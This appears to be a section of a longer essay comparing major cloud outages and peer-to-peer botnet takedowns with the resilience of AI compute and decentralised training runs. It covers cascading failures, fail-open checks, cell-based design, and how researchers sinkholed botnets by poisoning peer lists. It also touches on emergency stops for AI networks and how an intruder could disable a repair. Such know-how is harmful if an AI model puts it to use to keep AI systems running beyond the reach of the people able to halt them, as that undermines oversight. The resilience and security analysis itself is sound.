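Google Cloud's control plane is spread over many regions, each with its own database and its own copy of a program called Service Control, which checks whether a request is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 12 June 2025, Service Control crashed in every region at once.

According to Google's incident report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), the mistake occurred on 29 May, when engineers added a feature that crashed if it read a policy record with certain fields blank. They rolled it out region by region as a precaution, but the fault did not show because no policy record used the new code yet. Two weeks later, an automated update added a record with those fields blank. Google copies policy records worldwide within seconds because a customer's quota applies everywhere, so Service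 Control read the new record and crashed in every region.

Google's central control also helped with the repair. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty feature everywhere within 40 minutes. Most regions recovered within two hours. One of the largest took longer because its programs all queried the same database at once as they restarted and overloaded it. Existing rented machines and data streams were unaffected.

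The main outage lasted three hours, but Vertex AI, Google's platform for running AI models, took about seven and a half hours to recover fully. VentureBeat reported that some OpenAI users could not log in and that Anthropic's Claude had an elevated error rate. SiliconANGLE (2025) also lists Replit, a service for writing software with AI, and the chatbot company Character Technologies among the affected companies.

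Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, used Google Cloud for a few of its services. Its platform for running AI models, Workers AI, also had trouble, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages*. A customer who had bought from both companies to avoid depending on one could have lost both services at once. Cloudflare (2025) also found that an emergency override for disconnecting users of its WARP network software had stopped working because it relied on the storage system that had failed. An emergency stop for an AI network should likewise not depend on that network. Google's public status page also went down with everything else, so the first notice to customers took about an hour.

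Google says it will now copy such records gradually and make Service Control "fail open", meaning that requests go through if a check breaks. Failing open is reasonable for quotas, where the worst result is that some customers use too much for a while, but it would be dangerous for identity checks, because an attacker could get in by crashing the check.

### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare had a worse outage of its own on 18 November 2025. Engineers triggered it while changing a database to improve security, so that each query would run under its user's own account instead of a shared one (Cloudflare, 2025). The change made one query return duplicate rows, which went into a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The file normally had about 60 entries. The duplicates pushed it past 200, the most that the program reading it allowed, and the program crashed.

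Cloudflare sends a new version of this file to its entire network every few minutes, because attackers change their methods quickly. Testing each version on a few machines first would have contained the mistake, but it would also have delayed the response to new attacks. At first only part of the database had the change, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's computers, happened to go down too.

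ThousandEyes (2025) reported that the outage affected OpenAI, Anthropic and many others. Most traffic flowed again after about three hours, and everything worked after nearly six. Cloudflare's Access service failed closed, meaning that nobody could log in to a protected application while the login check was broken. People who had already logged in stayed connected, and email delivery continued.

Cloudflare was running two generations of its traffic software at the time. The new one returned errors, while the old one kept working but rated every visitor as a likely bot, which affected only sites that used the rating to block visitors. Running different software on different machines therefore reduced the outage's impact a little, though Cloudflare had not planned it for that purpose and both versions read the same bad file.

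### A rescue that spread the failure

A longer Microsoft outage on 12 and 13 November 2026 affected the company's products in 74 countries and territories, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026).

Microsoft runs two independent gateway systems, built differently, so that its services can move from one to the other. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) describes how one such move contributed to an outage. About 15 hours beforehand, traffic from Teams, the chat and meeting service, moved to the gateway that also served email. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was already offline, and the extra load exposed a defect that Microsoft had introduced worldwide in July and that had caused no trouble for more than three months.

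Servers began to freeze, and Microsoft's systems redirected their traffic to the rest. This can cause the remaining servers to fail too, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 servers can each handle 100 requests a second and normally receive 70. If 14 are offline, the others receive about 81 each. If another service adds 15 per cent more traffic, they receive about 94. If six more servers then fail, the remaining 80 would each need to handle about 101, so they begin to fail too, and each failure increases the load on the rest.

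More than 80 per cent of the gateway's servers froze in under two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. A separate fault disabled the safeguards that should have kept the problem in one part of the network. When engineers restarted servers, the waiting traffic froze them again. The effect on AI services was modest. Some features of Microsoft's Copilot assistant failed, and so did the connections that OpenAI's and Anthropic's products use to read users' email and calendars.

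A smaller outage six weeks earlier had affected AI services directly. In Microsoft's Swedish region, a surge of internal requests used up the connections between a service that supports Azure OpenAI and that service's database. The automatic health checks required a working database connection, so the service's machines failed the checks and kept being restarted, which left fewer machines to handle the same work. Service recovered only when engineers removed the connection test from the health checks, almost six hours after the trouble began.

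| Outage | Trigger | What kept working | Duration | AI services affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Policy record with blank fields | Existing rented machines | 3 hours, or 7.5 for Vertex AI | Vertex AI, Claude, OpenAI logins, Replit |
| AWS, October 2025 | Collision between two copies of a program | Virtual machines already running | 14.5 hours | SageMaker, AWS's AI platform |
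| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized configuration file | Existing logins, email delivery | 3 hours, or nearly 6 for all services | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Dormant defect, extra traffic and missing servers | Most Teams chats and meetings | Almost 24 hours | Some Copilot features, OpenAI and Anthropic connections |

Converge Digest is the source for SageMaker's place in this table.

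### Where distance does help

In all four outages, the failure spread from machine to machine through software or settings. Damage to buildings and power supplies spreads much less easily. In October 2026 a power failure at one Google data centre in London disrupted 38 services for about six hours, but Google's other regions kept running. People across Europe still noticed the disruption, because the online bank Revolut depended on that site.

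AWS's regions in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain went down in March 2026. An outage tracker quoted in Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) attributes this to drone strikes, the kind of attack Baran had in mind. Both outages were still listed as unresolved in November. Customers could not recover some of the data they had stored only in those regions, though a copy on another continent would have survived.

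### Ten cells instead of one service

After its November outage, Microsoft decided to shrink its failure zones and partition its gateway capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). This is a step towards cell-based design, in which the operator runs several complete copies of a service, called cells. Each cell has its own servers, database and coordinator, and serves a fixed share of the users.

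Suppose a service divides its 10,000 users into ten cells of 1,000. If one cell fails, 10 per cent of the users lose the service and the rest are unaffected. The average user may be no better off, since a cell that is down for an hour a year leaves its users without the service for as long as an undivided service with the same downtime would. But all the users are unlikely to lose the service at once.

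That benefit disappears if an update reaches all ten cells at once, so the operator has to update them one after another. If a new cell gets the update every 30 minutes and a fault takes 70 minutes to appear, three cells will have the update by then, and 30 per cent of users are affected. Google and Microsoft both introduced their faulty code gradually, but this didn't help because the defects stayed dormant until the code was everywhere. Operators therefore have to stage changes to data and settings as well as to programs. Even this would not stop an attacker whose malicious code stays dormant until it has reached every cell.

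Cells also have to avoid taking over each other's traffic. If one of ten cells fails and its users move to the other nine, each of those gets 11 per cent more traffic, which starts a cascade unless they have enough spare capacity to absorb it.

Cells help against intruders only if each has its own administrative credentials. They usually still share the system that distributes updates and the one that directs users to their cells, and an attacker would probably target those. Cells suit an AI service that answers separate requests. They help less with a single large training run, which would have to be split into smaller runs that each produce a different model.

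### How researchers attacked peer-to-peer botnets

The operator of a botnet, like the owner of an AI cluster, has to protect the system that coordinates the machines, but faces more determined opponents. In a centralised botnet, the hijacked machines, called bots, take orders from a command server. If the police seize that server, the bots remain infected but receive no more orders, unless the operator has prepared a replacement, as the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers effectively had. Many operators therefore switched to peer-to-peer designs, in which bots pass orders to one another.

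Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013), in *SoK*, examined how well these designs resist attack. They treated a botnet as a graph in which each bot is a point, with an arrow to every bot on its peer list, the list of neighbours it contacts. To break up a botnet, a defender has to change the arrows. A sinkholing attack redirects all the bots to a machine the defender controls, while a partitioning attack splits the network into useless fragments.

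Defenders first have to find the bots. A crawler asks one bot for its peer list, then asks the bots on that list for theirs, and so on. But it can't contact bots behind firewalls or home routers, so it left 60 to 87 per cent of the addresses it collected unverified. Rossow and colleagues also placed their own machines, called sensors, in the networks and recorded which bots contacted them. Comparing the two methods showed that crawling can underestimate a botnet's size a hundredfold. Some of the botnets had more than a million bots.

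The attacks were possible because bots have to cooperate with their peers but can't check who those peers are without a central authority. Sybil attacks exploit the same inability to verify identities.

Suppose a bot has ten neighbours and regularly asks them for new ones. A defender's machine joins, answers each request with the addresses of nine more of the defender's machines, and stays online. As the bot's real neighbours go offline, it replaces them with addresses it has received. Once all ten neighbours belong to the defender, the bot is cut off from the botnet, even though the defender hasn't disabled any other bot. Researchers manipulated peer lists to sinkhole the first version of Kelihos, a spam botnet, in September 2011 and the second in March 2012. A third version was still active when Rossow and colleagues wrote.

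Other botnets resisted better. Sality's bots track their peers' reputations, which makes it much harder for newcomers to displace established neighbours. The peer-to-peer version of Zeus, which stole banking passwords, blocked machines that contacted its bots too often. After attacks cut their peer-to-peer connections, several botnets restored them through backup channels.

Sality had been active for five years, and the shortest-lived family in the study for eight months. Long survival does not prove that a botnet's design is strong. ZeroAccess was among the longest-surviving families, yet Rossow and colleagues found it fairly easy to sinkhole in principle. It may have survived because nobody had seriously tried, which could also explain the clean record of open training runs.

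### GameOver Zeus and Mozi

In mid-2014, police and researchers from several countries attacked GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of the Zeus botnet, which by common estimates had infected between 500,000 and a million computers. They poisoned its peer lists so that bots contacted servers the defenders controlled. The botnet also had a backup channel. Bots that lost their peers tried a new list of 1,000 domain names each week, and the criminals could reach them by registering any one of those names. With the help of court orders, the defenders seized or blocked the names at the same time as they poisoned the peer lists. If they had attacked only the peer lists, the criminals could have used the backup to reconnect the bots.

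The operation worked, but it took long preparation and international cooperation, whereas seizing a central server may take one court order. Within weeks, criminals were circulating a new version of the malware, though they had to start infecting computers again.

Mozi, a more recent botnet, was shut down in a different way. It consisted mainly of home routers and other small devices, which found each other through a public file-sharing network. In August 2023 most of it suddenly stopped operating. The security company ESET later found that somebody had sent the bots an update, signed with the Mozi operators' own private key, that shut the malware down. ESET suggested that the sender was either the operators or the Chinese authorities, with the operators' forced cooperation.

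Mozi had no command server to seize, but its bots accepted commands from anyone with the right key. Many peer-to-peer botnets work this way, including Nugache, one of the first, which used signed commands from 2006 onwards to prevent rivals and researchers from taking it over. These botnets decentralise the delivery of commands but keep the authority to issue them centralised, much as Bittensor does with its software upgrades. The design protects well against attempts to cut off communication with the bots, but not against someone who obtains the key.

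### How far the comparison carries

The outages show how far a failure can spread through a control plane, but they probably understate how long an attack on it would last. Google's engineers could switch off the faulty feature in 40 minutes because their tools still worked and nobody was interfering with the repair. An intruder with the same access could have restored the bad record or disabled the switch, and might have struck at the busiest hour. The outages also almost exclusively concern availability, so they do not show how a provider would discover that an intruder had been quietly altering its customers' models.

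Botnets do have opponents, but they can tolerate losses that a training run cannot. If each bot is online 90 per cent of the time, a botnet sends roughly 90 per cent of the spam it could. If a model is split into 16 stages, each on one volunteer's machine with the same availability, all 16 are online together only 18.5 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁶). With two machines for each stage, all 16 stages are available together 85 per cent of the time. Replication therefore helps a great deal, but the training run still needs far more coordination than the botnet. It also has to exchange large amounts of data on schedule, while a bot can wait hours for its next order.

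A botnet's operator also doesn't much care if a few thousand bots return nonsense, or if the owners of the infected machines can read the spam those machines send. The use of AI computing most like a botnet is a volunteer network that answers unrelated questions with a model small enough to fit on one machine. When a volunteer drops out, the network loses little more than that volunteer's share of the work.
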